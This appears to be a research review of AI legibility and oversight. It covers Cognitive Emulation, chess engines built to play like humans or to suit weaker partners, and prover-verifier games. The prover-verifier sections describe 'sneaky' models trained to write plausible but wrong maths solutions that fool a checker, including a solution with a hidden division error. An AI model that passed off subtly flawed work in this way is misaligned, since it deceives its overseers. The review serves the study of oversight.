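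Human ability is also not a fixed limit. People became much better at arithmetic after the invention of positional numerals, in which a digit's value depends on its place, although their brains had not changed. An emulation that learned a better notation or a new technique might exceed today's human level in the same way. Developers would need to consider what it learned as well as how they had built it.

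### Readable parts in an unreadable whole

The contract chain has six steps, and a lawyer can read all of them in a few minutes. A system that did most of a law firm's work might have thousands. A person could understand every step and still not know what the system would do, because the steps affect one another.

Leahy and Alfour recount a former Oracle employee's description of the company's database software, which has millions of lines of code. A programmer can read code line by line, unlike the numbers inside a neural network. But thousands of settings interact in ways that nobody fully understands, so after changing a single line, programmers have to run millions of tests, which takes days. Leahy and Alfour use this second-hand story to argue that neural networks are even harder to understand, but it also shows that a system can be hard to understand even when people can read each of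 its parts.

A closer example is Voyager, a research system that uses GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to play the video game *Minecraft*. GPT-4 controls the game only by writing short programs called skills, and later skills can reuse earlier ones. The system can therefore take on harder tasks without changing the language model, and people can read what it has learned. Leahy and Alfour describe Voyager as one of their early inspirations.

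Its library of skills soon became messy. Some were sensible, such as making a chest or mining coal. Others were needlessly specific, such as catching five fish safely, or a second version of a skill for mining five pieces of coal. A good programmer would write one mining skill and let the user choose the material and the amount. Each extra skill is easy to read, but a reviewer has to work out which ones overlap and which one the system will use.

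Leahy and Alfour propose to prevent this sprawl with methods from software engineering, such as type systems, which catch certain errors before a program runs, and measures of code complexity. People could also review the code before it runs, monitor and pause it while it runs, or study the record afterwards.

This reply is convincing for parts made of ordinary code. Engineers build large, dependable software systems, and Leahy and Alfour cite flight control as a model of rigour. These methods help less when a part calls a language model. In the contract example, a type system could guarantee that the third step returns a number of days, but not that the number is correct.

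### The roadmap for "cognitive software"

By December 2024, Cognitive Emulation had become the last of five phases in a broader plan for what Leahy and Alfour call cognitive software. They use the term for programs that do work you could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but could not yet write as ordinary code. They said that the phases would overlap in practice and that they had already done a fair amount of work on the last two.

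The first phase had produced Tactics, a platform for writing small AI programs and running them as online services. It handled databases, user accounts and other routine work that had slowed the company's researchers. Tactics made cognitive software easier to build, but did not by itself make the language models easier to understand.

For the second phase, the company designed a programming language called CTAC, which is about halfway between ordinary code and written instructions to a language model. Ltac, a language for building proofs in the theorem prover Coq, partly inspired the design. Ltac has a command that tries a step and restores the earlier state of the proof if the step fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted similar commands for AI programs, including one that would examine a program's recent actions and stop it for human review if something seemed wrong. Users could already try CTAC,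 but its designers called it "an early proof of concept".

The third phase aimed to add more skills without Voyager's sprawl. Leahy and Alfour said the company had built tools that analysed neural networks directly to help programmers correct their prompts, but these were not ready for wider release.

The fourth phase was the most direct attempt to reduce the Magic inside language models. Developers would teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time and check how the model had absorbed it. If this led to unwanted conclusions, they could undo the change. Ideally, they would start with an Empty Language Model, trained on patterns but not on facts, so they would know which facts it contained. In the contract review, such a model might be able to process legal sentences but contain only the law its developers had chosen to teach it.

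Conjecture could not afford to develop a true Empty Language Model. Instead, it worked on fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model and tried to predict what the model would infer from new facts. Leahy and Alfour called this research highly speculative but reported significant progress, without giving results. Even if the method worked, developers would still not know everything the model had learned before fine-tuning.

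The roadmap left Cognitive Emulation itself for the fifth phase. One milestone would be to turn experts' unwritten techniques, such as the tricks mathematicians teach one another for proving theorems, into software that others could reuse. The experts would also learn from the systems while building them. But the roadmap contains no demonstration that this works, and no test of whether a general system built this way would stay near human level.

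In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. In August, the roadmap was still the newest article on Conjecture's website. Companies close for many reasons, so the closure is weak evidence against Cognitive Emulation. But Conjecture's public results were mainly a platform and an early programming language, and neither shows that developers can limit a general system to human ability by building it from parts they understand.

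## Chess engines weakened, trained on human games, or built for weaker partners

Conjecture published no measurements of how closely a limited system would resemble people or how much performance it would lose, but chess researchers have measured both. Chess programs, known as engines, have been better than any person since about 2005. People found them less fun and less instructive to play against, so programmers started making weaker versions. Websites also keep records of billions of games between people, which show the moves that players of every strength make.

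Researchers have used these records to test whether a weaker engine plays more like a person. They have also tried to build strong engines whose games a much weaker partner could take over midway.

Both lines of research measure skill with Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game between them. If a player's rating is d points higher than her opponent's, her expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

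expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%.

### Limiting an engine's search or training

The usual way to weaken an engine is to limit how many moves ahead it searches. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this kind of weakening makes an engine's choices more human. It took positions from games between people on Lichess, a free chess website, and counted how often an engine chose the move the person had played.

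The researchers sorted the games into nine bins by the players' ratings, from the 1100s to the 1900s, with 10,000 games in each. The average rating on Lichess was 1525, and about 10% of players were above 2000, so the bins covered most ordinary players. They left out each side's first five moves, which many people know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the player's clock. About 500,000 positions remained in each bin.

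Weakening Stockfish, the computer chess champion at the time, did not make it human-like. The researchers tested 15 versions, which searched between one and 15 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. These versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and all of them predicted 1900-rated players best. If weakening had made the engine human-like, a version that played at about the level of an 1100-rated person should have predicted 1100-rated people best. The strongest version was the best predictor of even a fairly weak player's next move, although it played far better than that player.

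This is likely because people at every level try to play good moves and often succeed. When an opponent captures a piece, for example, both a beginner and a champion will usually recapture. A strong engine finds these moves too, so it chooses the same move as a weak player whenever that player gets the position right.

Limiting an engine's search makes it play worse, but its mistakes differ from those of weak human players. An engine that looks only three moves ahead won't leave its queen where the opponent can take it immediately, but it will miss a trap that takes seven moves to work. A beginner might recognise the trap from a lesson and then leave the queen undefended.

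Strength and human-likeness were also only loosely related among the Stockfish versions. The version that searched one move ahead matched human moves more often than the one that searched five. The versions that searched 11, 13 and 15 moves ahead matched them almost equally often, despite differing considerably in strength.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tried stopping an engine's training early. They compared eight versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, from different stages of its training. The strongest matched up to 46% of human moves, while the weakest never matched more than about 26%. Each version was about equally accurate for players of every rating. For example, one matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

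An early version of Leela is weak because it still plays almost at random, which beginners don't do. This fits Olah's suspicion that undertrained models rely on confused concepts, although the experiment measured Leela's moves, not its concepts.

A stronger engine doesn't always predict human moves better. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of Leela, and the weakest matched slightly more human moves than the strongest, 44.5% against 44.0%. But the three versions of Stockfish in the same paper matched more human moves the further ahead they searched.

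### Maia, an engine trained on human games

McIlroy-Young and colleagues then took the general design of AlphaZero's network and trained it on human games to predict the move a person would play instead of the move most likely to win. They made nine models, called Maia, one for each rating bin, and trained each on 12 million games. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman strength by playing that many games against itself, so the choice of games, not a lack of data, kept the Maia models near human level.

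| Engine | How the researchers set its strength | Players it predicted best | Share of their moves it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1 move ahead | Less search | 1900s | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, 15 moves ahead | More search | 1900s | 41.1% |
| Leela, early version | Less training | 1100s | 26.3% |
| Leela, late version | More training | 1900s | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | Games between players in the 1100s | 1200s | 50.8% |
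| Maia 1500 | Games between players in the 1500s | 1700s | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | Games between players in the 1900s | 1900s | 52.9% |

Across the nine bins, the Maia models matched between 46% and 52.9% of players' moves. Each model was most accurate for players near the rating it was trained on, usually those one bin higher, and less accurate for much weaker or stronger players. A developer could therefore choose a rating and get moves typical of people at that rating, which neither way of weakening an engine had achieved.

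Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 still chose the same move in 65% of positions. This supports the explanation for Stockfish's results, because if weak and strong players usually make the same moves, an engine doesn't have to be weak to predict weak players.

Adding even a little search to Maia made it 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting human moves. Search helps an engine find better moves, but they are often not moves a person would play.

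A model that imitates people also learns their mistakes, which is useful for studying people but a disadvantage in an adviser. Maia predicted blunders better than Leela did. The researchers trained a separate network to predict when a player was about to blunder, defined as making a move that cuts the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. It was right 71.7% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. Predictions like these could help an overseer choose which decisions to check twice, but the researchers did not try this.

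They also didn't ask whether people could understand Maia's moves or catch its errors, so the experiment measured only human-likeness.

### Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3

Training nine separate models made their predictions inconsistent. They might predict that players rated 1300 find the right move in a position, players rated 1400 miss it and players rated 1500 find it again, although people rarely improve like this. Tang and colleagues replaced the nine models with a single one, Maia-2, which takes both players' ratings as inputs. It matched 53.3% of human moves on average across three groups of players, compared with 51.4% for the best of the original models.

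The gain in consistency was larger. Tang and colleagues counted the positions in which the probability of the correct move rose steadily as they increased the player's rating. This happened in 27% of positions with Maia-2 and about 1% with the original models. This is a strict test, since one dip anywhere on the scale disqualifies a position. A developer who raises Maia-2's rating a little is more likely to get a slightly better player, instead of one that differs unpredictably.

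*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a chess engine that works like a language model but predicts the next move instead of the next word. Allie learned from 91 million human games, and it also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. On about 884,000 new positions, it matched 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the Maia model closest to each player's rating and 53.7% for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was not intended to play chess.

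Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an engine that imitates human moves gets the results a human would. Over several weeks, 2,412 people played 7,483 games against versions of Allie and Maia. The basic version of Allie imitated players with the same rating as its opponent. It roughly matched the strength of most opponents, but against those rated about 2500 it performed like a player rated 2136. A single blunder can lose a game, so an engine can match many of an expert's moves and still lose to experts.

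Maia was too strong for weak opponents, performing like a player rated 1251 against players rated about 1100. This may be because Maia chooses the move people are most likely to play, which leaves out many of the rarer mistakes that individuals make.

To make Allie stronger against experts, the researchers let it search further in positions where a person would think longer:

number of continuations explored = c × predicted thinking time

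Here c is a constant that sets the total amount of search. Adaptive search reduced the average difference between Allie's performance and its opponents' ratings from 127 points to 49. Spreading the same amount of search evenly over all positions reduced it only to 80. With adaptive search, Allie performed at 2528 against opponents rated about 2500.

Unlike Maia, Allie did not become less human-like when it searched. With search, it matched human moves 55.9% of the time overall, and it matched the moves of players above 2300 better than it did without search. Search can therefore make an engine's play less or more human-like, depending on how the engine uses it and which players it is meant to resemble.

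One player liked that Allie made understandable mistakes, unlike the absurd ones Stockfish made at its weakest setting. Others complained that it blundered late in games or thought for a long time when there was only one reasonable move. All of them knew they were playing an engine, so their comments don't show whether they could have told Allie apart from a person.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy on the same positions to 57.1% with a model called Maia-3. Nobody can expect a model to reach 100%, because the same person doesn't always play the same move in the same position. The researchers also used the network design to make Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger, and concluded that strength and compatibility with people need not conflict.

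This is encouraging for designers, but Maia-3 learned from human games, and the stronger Leela is a separate network that learned from games an engine played against itself. A good design can improve both kinds of engine, but the developer still has to choose which to run.

### Engines that a weaker partner can follow

An engine that imitates ordinary players gives up all its superhuman strength. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) wanted to keep more of that strength. They pointed out that people often play a move an engine recommends and then cannot follow it up. Such a move may be best only if the engine also plays the rest of the game.

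They therefore proposed a takeover test. A strong engine's moves count as legible if a much weaker player can take over at any point and still play well. The test requires no explanation in words, which suits chess because a good move may have no short explanation.

The researchers turned this idea into two games played by teams, each with a strong senior engine and a weak junior one. The junior was usually Maia 1100, which plays at about the 20th percentile on Lichess. The opposing senior was a small version of Leela with an estimated rating of 3050.

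In the first format, a coin toss before each move decides whether the senior or the junior makes it, and they cannot consult each other. The senior therefore has to leave positions that the junior can handle. In the second format, a popular chess variant called hand and brain, the senior is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight. The junior is the hand and decides which knight to move and where.

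Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of senior:

- The tree agent is Maia with search added. It explores future positions using only Maia's predictions and evaluations, so it plans around the moves that a player like its partner would make.
- The expector has a model of each of the other players. In the coin-toss format, it considers the four possible results of the next two coin tosses and chooses the move with the highest average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it names the piece with the highest average chance of winning, given the moves Maia might make with it.
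- The attuned agent is Leela after further training on 10,000 games in which Leela and Maia played as a team.

Suppose an attack gives a team an 80% chance of winning if the senior makes its next move, but only 30% if the junior does. A quieter move gives 65% and 60%. A senior that expects to play the rest of the game itself would attack. The expector would choose the quieter move, because its chances average 62.5%, compared with 55% for the attack.

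### Scores with and without a partner

Each new senior then played with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. A draw counted as half a win, so equal teams would each score 50%.

| Senior | Coin-toss teams | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (coin-toss version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
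| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents beat Leela in both team games, although Leela beat them easily in ordinary chess. The contrast was greatest for the tree agent, which scored almost nothing against Leela on its own but whose team won 60% of the points in hand and brain.

A good senior needed to be stronger than its partner as well as compatible with it. Maia 1100 was as weak as the junior and as similar to it as possible, but it lost heavily as a senior. Leela's being too strong for its partner therefore cannot be the only reason it lost.

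The scores in ordinary chess give a rough idea of the legibility tax. A score of 14% corresponds to a deficit of about 315 Elo points. The expector would still be far stronger than almost any person, so the tax is much smaller than Maia's. Some of the deficit may come from the expector's more limited search, which considers only five moves and evaluates each less thoroughly than Leela would.

The original attuned agent learned from the moves of both Leela and Maia in the team games. When the researchers trained a version on Leela's moves alone, it kept more of its strength in ordinary chess, scoring 36.5% against Leela, a deficit of only about 95 rating points. But it gained less from its partnership, scoring 52% in the coin-toss game, compared with 55% for the original.

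### Helping a partner or tricking an opponent

A team can win because its junior plays well or because the other team's junior plays badly. To separate these effects, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In the coin-toss game, the expector's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points each, compared with 1.16. But the expector's junior lost 3.37 points per move while Leela's junior lost 4.21, so the expector's advantage on the juniors' moves (0.84 points) was larger than its disadvantage on its own (0.21).

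Some of that advantage came from setting traps for the opposing junior. A version of the expector that considered only how to trick the opponents scored 62.5% against Leela, while one that considered only how to help its own partner scored 57%.

In hand and brain, the tree agent scored best, but its partner made slightly worse moves with the agent's guidance than it would have made alone. The researchers found signs that the team won by provoking its opponents into mistakes. A high score in these games therefore doesn't prove that a senior's moves are easy to follow. The helping-only expector's more modest 57% is better evidence of that.

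Even a perfect score on the takeover test would cover only part of what an overseer needs. The test is useful for someone who might have to stop a system halfway through a task, because stopping it does little good if nobody can manage the resulting situation. Hamade and colleagues compare the coin-toss game to a self-driving car that may have to hand control to its driver at any moment. But a driver can take over on an easy stretch of road without knowing whether the car took the right exit. An overseer also needs to judge a system's decisions, and the juniors never had to judge whether a senior's move was a mistake or whether to accept it.

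The test is also easier to run in chess than elsewhere, because the rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and everyone agrees who won. If an engineer takes over a half-finished program from an AI system, the program may seem to work for months before a hidden fault appears, so researchers would need another way to score the handoff.

### Unfamiliar partners

The juniors in these games were simulated, and a senior could have learned to suit Maia's quirks instead of people's. To see how well the results carried over, Hamade and colleagues paired the expector with 23 models, each trained to imitate a particular person on Lichess. The expector had only a general Maia model of players with a similar rating, but this was usually enough to give it an advantage. It clearly beat Leela with 18 of the 23 partners, though its median score was 53.3%, lower than its 66.5% with Maia 1100.

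Agents built for Maia 1900 also beat Leela when they played with Maia 1100, but agents built for Maia 1100 did worse with Maia 1900 and lost in three of six tests. The researchers suspect that these agents took risks to set traps that a 1900-rated player would avoid.

The agents failed when the partner played in a different style. Hamade and colleagues weakened Stockfish until it was about as strong as Maia 1100 and used it as the junior. With this junior, the expector built for Maia scored only 44%, while a version built for the weakened Stockfish scored 55%. A developer who tested a system only with a weakened engine could therefore misjudge how well it would work with people.

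A manager's skill at chess does not guarantee strong results for its team. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated teams of the chess engines Maia and Leela, with a manager choosing between their moves whenever they disagreed. When the two were of similar strength, Maia alone scored 40% against the opposing engine and Leela alone scored 35%. With a strong version of Stockfish as manager, the team scored 48%. Letting Stockfish search much further ahead raised the team's score only to about 50%, although that version would have scored 94% playing its own moves.

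A network that learned to manage from the results of the team's games did better, with 54%. It had no training as a chess player and was not given the two suggested moves. Stockfish probably did worse as a manager because it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when its weaker partners would be playing. Both managers did worse as the partners became more unequal, and in the most unequal teams neither did better than Leela alone.

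### Experiments with human players

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), 21 club players played a modified form of hand and brain with Maia. Maia always played at a rating of 1500, so the experiment did not compare an ordinary strong engine with one built for weaker partners.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, came closer to a takeover test. They compared two ways for an assistant to choose a single move before a person plays the rest of the game. Stockfish chooses the move that is best if perfect play follows. The value-aware assistant chooses the move that is best if someone with the person's rating continues:

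chosen move = the move a with the highest Q(s, a)

Here s is the position and Q(s, a) is the expected result after move a if a human-like player makes the remaining moves. The researchers estimated Q with a network trained on 256 million positions from human games.

Twenty players from local chess clubs played 600 games. Each game started just after a move chosen by Stockfish, by the value-aware assistant or by the person who originally played the position. The participant then played on against a human-like engine. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the value-aware moves than after Stockfish's, and the weakest group's win rate was more than 35 percentage points higher. Players rated above 2000 showed no difference.

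This is the best evidence so far that real people can benefit when a strong engine allows for their weaknesses. But the researchers chose positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points over Stockfish. In simulations with random positions, the advantage was about 2 points for players rated 800 and 0.3 for players rated 2400. So the experiment shows that the effect can be large, but not that it is common.

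It also shows the danger of relying on simulated partners. The model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points at every level, but the weakest players benefited more than predicted and the strongest showed no benefit. Hamade and colleagues' results might change just as much if the juniors were human.

The participants could not reject the assistant's move, and nobody asked whether they understood it. Some of the benefit may have come from tricking the opponent, because the model expected both sides to make human mistakes. If winning were all that mattered, Stockfish could play the whole game. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes helping a person play better from building a team that beats the engine alone.

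How much an assistant should adapt to its partner depends on how many decisions the partner still makes. Narayanan and colleagues simulated games in which the assistant could step in repeatedly. For players rated 800, value-aware moves were better than Stockfish's even when the assistant made up to half of the moves. For players rated 2400, this advantage disappeared once the assistant made more than about 5% of the moves. With enough help, the rest of the game no longer resembled the person's typical play, and Stockfish's assumption that strong moves would follow became the more accurate one.

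## Grade-school mathematics and the accuracy cost of checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, trained a language model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. The small models had to judge whether each solution was correct, whereas the junior engines in the chess experiments never had to decide whether a senior's move was a mistake. People also found the larger model's solutions easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the answer right.

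### Completeness and soundness

A verifier can fail in two ways: it can reject good work or accept bad work. Completeness rules out the first failure and soundness rules out the second. If v(x, z) is the verifier's verdict on solution z to problem x, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject, then Kirchner and colleagues define them roughly like this:

- Completeness: for every x, the helpful prover's solution is correct and v(x, z) = 1.
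- Soundness: for every x and every incorrect z that a prover of the same kind could write, v(x, z) = 0.

A teacher who marks every answer correct never rejects a correct one, so her marking is complete, but it is not sound because she also accepts wrong answers. If she marked every answer wrong, her marking would be sound but useless. Neither people nor neural networks fully meet both standards, so the researchers looked for a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and is hard to fool with limited effort.

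Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed learning such a verifier through a game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They borrowed the idea from the theory of computation, which studies how a weak but trusted verifier can use the help of a powerful but untrusted prover. In one of their experiments, the verifier had to say whether a picture contained a blue plus sign, and the prover always argued that it did. The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to check that spot. When there was no sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most similar patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

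### The game, round by round

Kirchner and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and word problems with known answers. In the main experiment, the prover's initial training used about 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier's.

In each round, the verifier first trains on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to give the correct ones higher scores. The prover then trains against that verifier, with a prompt that randomly assigns it a helpful or sneaky role. It earns a reward for high-scoring solutions, which must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role.

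After each round, the researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data. Both models restart from their original state, so only this data changes between rounds. If a trick worked in one round, the verifier trains on it as an example of a mistake in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

In theory, the prover's reward r depends on the verifier's score v and on whether the solution fits the prover's role (q = 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't). It has to meet two conditions:

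r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

Under the first condition, a solution that fits the role always earns a higher reward than one that doesn't, however convincing the other is. Under the second, the more convincing of two solutions that fit the role earns the higher reward.

The theory models the game with the verifier as leader and the prover as follower. The verifier commits to a way of judging that accounts for the prover's best response. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing. If the verifier accepted even one incorrect solution, the sneaky prover could score higher by writing it, and the verifier's score would fall. The verifier would also lose points if it rejected the helpful prover's correct solutions. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the verifier and helpful prover satisfy completeness and soundness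 exactly when they form part of such an equilibrium.

Anil and colleagues showed that if the prover has to commit first, the verifier can exploit any useful information in its messages, so the prover's best strategy is to reveal nothing. They called this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of producing so much noise that nobody can tell what is true.

The proof assumes that a prover could write any solution, which no real model can, and nothing guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium. The reward that worked best in practice also broke the first condition, because it gave every solution with a below-average score the same penalty, whether or not the solution fitted the prover's role. When the reward put the role first, helpful and sneaky solutions stayed easy to tell apart by style. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style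 instead of finding the mistakes.

### What happened to the solutions

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

The researchers measured legibility for people by asking 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. An adult with ten minutes could solve most of these problems, so the time limit simulated a capability gap. After leaving out four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

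The contractors could reliably judge solutions from the original model, which had trained on mathematics written by people. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the prover trained only for correctness, making nearly twice as many errors according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where an overseer is most needed.

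The game reversed this decline. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did as well as they had with the original model, although the prover was much better at mathematics. This is encouraging because no person had rated the solutions for clarity during training, which used the small verifier in place of human readers.

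The sneaky prover's solutions also changed. An early one claimed that the key to a problem about selling lemonade was the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one was for a problem about two flatmates splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. It set out every step neatly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, an error that a reader in a hurry could easily miss. As a result, it had the flatmates buying four gallons instead of three and paying $100 each instead of $75.

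People seemed to find these later deceptions harder to spot, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month. They may have been tired by the later rounds or learned from the earlier ones. The improvement in the helpful prover's solutions is better established, because the main study mixed the rounds at random.

### How large the tax was

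Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of OpenAI's model trained to write checkable solutions at 60%, compared with 80% for the one trained only for correctness. The legibility tax, the accuracy lost by making solutions checkable, was therefore about 20 percentage points. OpenAI says training with the prover-verifier game kept half of the improvement from training only for correctness, which would put the original model's accuracy at about 40%.

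Kirchner and colleagues think this comparison may overstate how much accuracy is lost by making solutions checkable. They could have stopped training the correctness-only prover earlier, when it was less accurate but its solutions were easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop. The checkable prover also had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, which may have lowered its accuracy.

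In other ways the experiment was an easy case. It covered only one kind of problem, whose solutions follow a standard pattern. The method also needs correct answers for training, which developers lack for the tasks where they most need help with oversight. They would have to hope that a model trained to be clear about arithmetic would also be clear about a business plan, which the experiment did not test.

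### How much smaller the verifier should be

A verifier can be too weak or too strong for the game to work. When the verifier had used a ten-thousandth as much computing power as the prover, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the fraction was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth, the game worked much as described above. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate, but its solutions were again hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round.

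Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while one very similar to the prover makes mistakes the prover can easily predict. They acknowledge that better settings might have fixed both problems. Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. When they trained new sneaky provers to attack a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, none succeeded after the first round, but some attacks on a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size still worked until round four.

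Closing the gap between the models did not produce clearer solutions, which complicates the argument for keeping an AI system close to its overseer's level. Perhaps a verifier as able as the prover can follow work that a weaker reader can't. A developer who wants people to understand a system's work may do better to train it for a reader weaker than itself. However, the experiment closed the gap by enlarging the verifier rather than weakening the prover, so it doesn't show what a less capable prover would have done.

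### Other measurements of the tax

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) later used a test much like the one in which a weak chess engine took over from a strong one. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, they gave weak models the beginning of a stronger model's working and had them finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer portions and averaged the weak models' accuracy. The study covered 12 openly available models and about 84,000 pieces of working on mathematics, science and logic.

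More accurate models tended to write working that was less useful to weaker models, but the correlation was only −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 no relationship. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, was the most accurate at 81% but came 11th out of 12 for usefulness. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came first for usefulness and was among the four most accurate. Using only the 12 models' overall ranks, the correlation is about −0.17. There may be a general trade-off, but some developers have avoided most of it, intentionally or not.

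Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether weak models could check a solution, not just continue it, by having them judge whether the working was correct. In mathematics, the two abilities were closely linked. When the working was more useful, a larger share of the solutions that the weak models marked as wrong really were wrong, with a correlation of 0.90 for errors the researchers had planted and 0.87 for natural ones. In graduate-level science, the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the weak models lacked the facts needed to judge whether the premises were true. The study included no human readers, and it doesn't show that making working more useful would make it easier to check.

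In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) found no loss of accuracy from training a model to write solutions that a weaker model could follow. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers and again if a 3-billion-parameter model could reach the right answer from the first part of its working. They cut the working off at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, so that the larger model could not rely on saving the important step for the end.

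| Test | Trained for correct answers only | Also trained for working that another model can continue |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 11.6% | 14.8% |

This makes it hard to argue that useful working always reduces accuracy. But the smaller model was a cooperative reader, and the training included no attempts to deceive it. The reward encouraged something like completeness but not soundness. The accuracy loss in OpenAI's experiment may have come partly from resisting deception, although the two experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

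### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues had suggested another way to reduce the tax, which was to let one model solve the problem however works best and train another to turn the result into a readable solution. Kim and Lee tried this by training a solver for correct answers alone and then leaving it unchanged. A second model, the translator, received the problem and the solver's working and wrote up the solution for a small verifier.

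The translator also had two roles. In the faithful role, it had to write a convincing solution with the same answer as the solver's. In the sneaky role, it was given the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness so that the verifier only has to accept correct solutions. Under the original definition, a prover that gets a single problem wrong is not fully checkable, even if the verifier catches the error. With the change, a system can be wrong about many problems and still be checkable, which is closer to what an overseer needs.

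The solver and translator were openly available Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was an openly available Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. Each system was tested on 1,024 grade-school math problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

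The tax vanished by this measure, but accuracy could hardly have fallen, because the translator was given the solver's final answer and told to finish with it, which it did 99.8% of the time. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the translations were easy to check, and Kim and Lee did not test them on people. Nor do they report how often the trained verifier accepted correct translations and rejected incorrect ones on the test problems. That figure matters because the solver was wrong 43% of the time, and the faithful translator had to write up those wrong answers too.

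The 22.3% for the ordinary game is also hard to interpret. That version kept only about 27% of the improvement from training for correctness, compared with about half in OpenAI's experiment, which used different models and a different training method. A likely reason, Kim and Lee point out, is that their ordinary prover had to write its solution straight away, while the translator could start from the solver's working. Some of the 35-point difference may therefore come from the lack of a rough draft rather than from the demand for checkable solutions. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary prover work out the problem privately first, which they leave for future research.

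One of the paper's examples shows why a test with people is needed. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and got 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator's version was shorter and tidier. It gave 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then stated the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same two steps but gave the answer as 126. In this one example, training removed the step a checker would most want to see, so a reader can tell which answer is right only by noticing that the question is about the total and doing the addition herself.

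### Whether a translation shows how the solver reached its answer

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. They also instruct the translator to use the same reasoning, but the reward checks only the answer. If the solver guessed, or remembered the answer from its training data, the translator could still write a proper derivation that the solver never made.

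This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the library lent 168 books, because the validity of a solution, like that of a proof checked by Lean, doesn't depend on where it came from. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately distinguish this kind of legibility from explaining how a model reasoned, and argue that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings.

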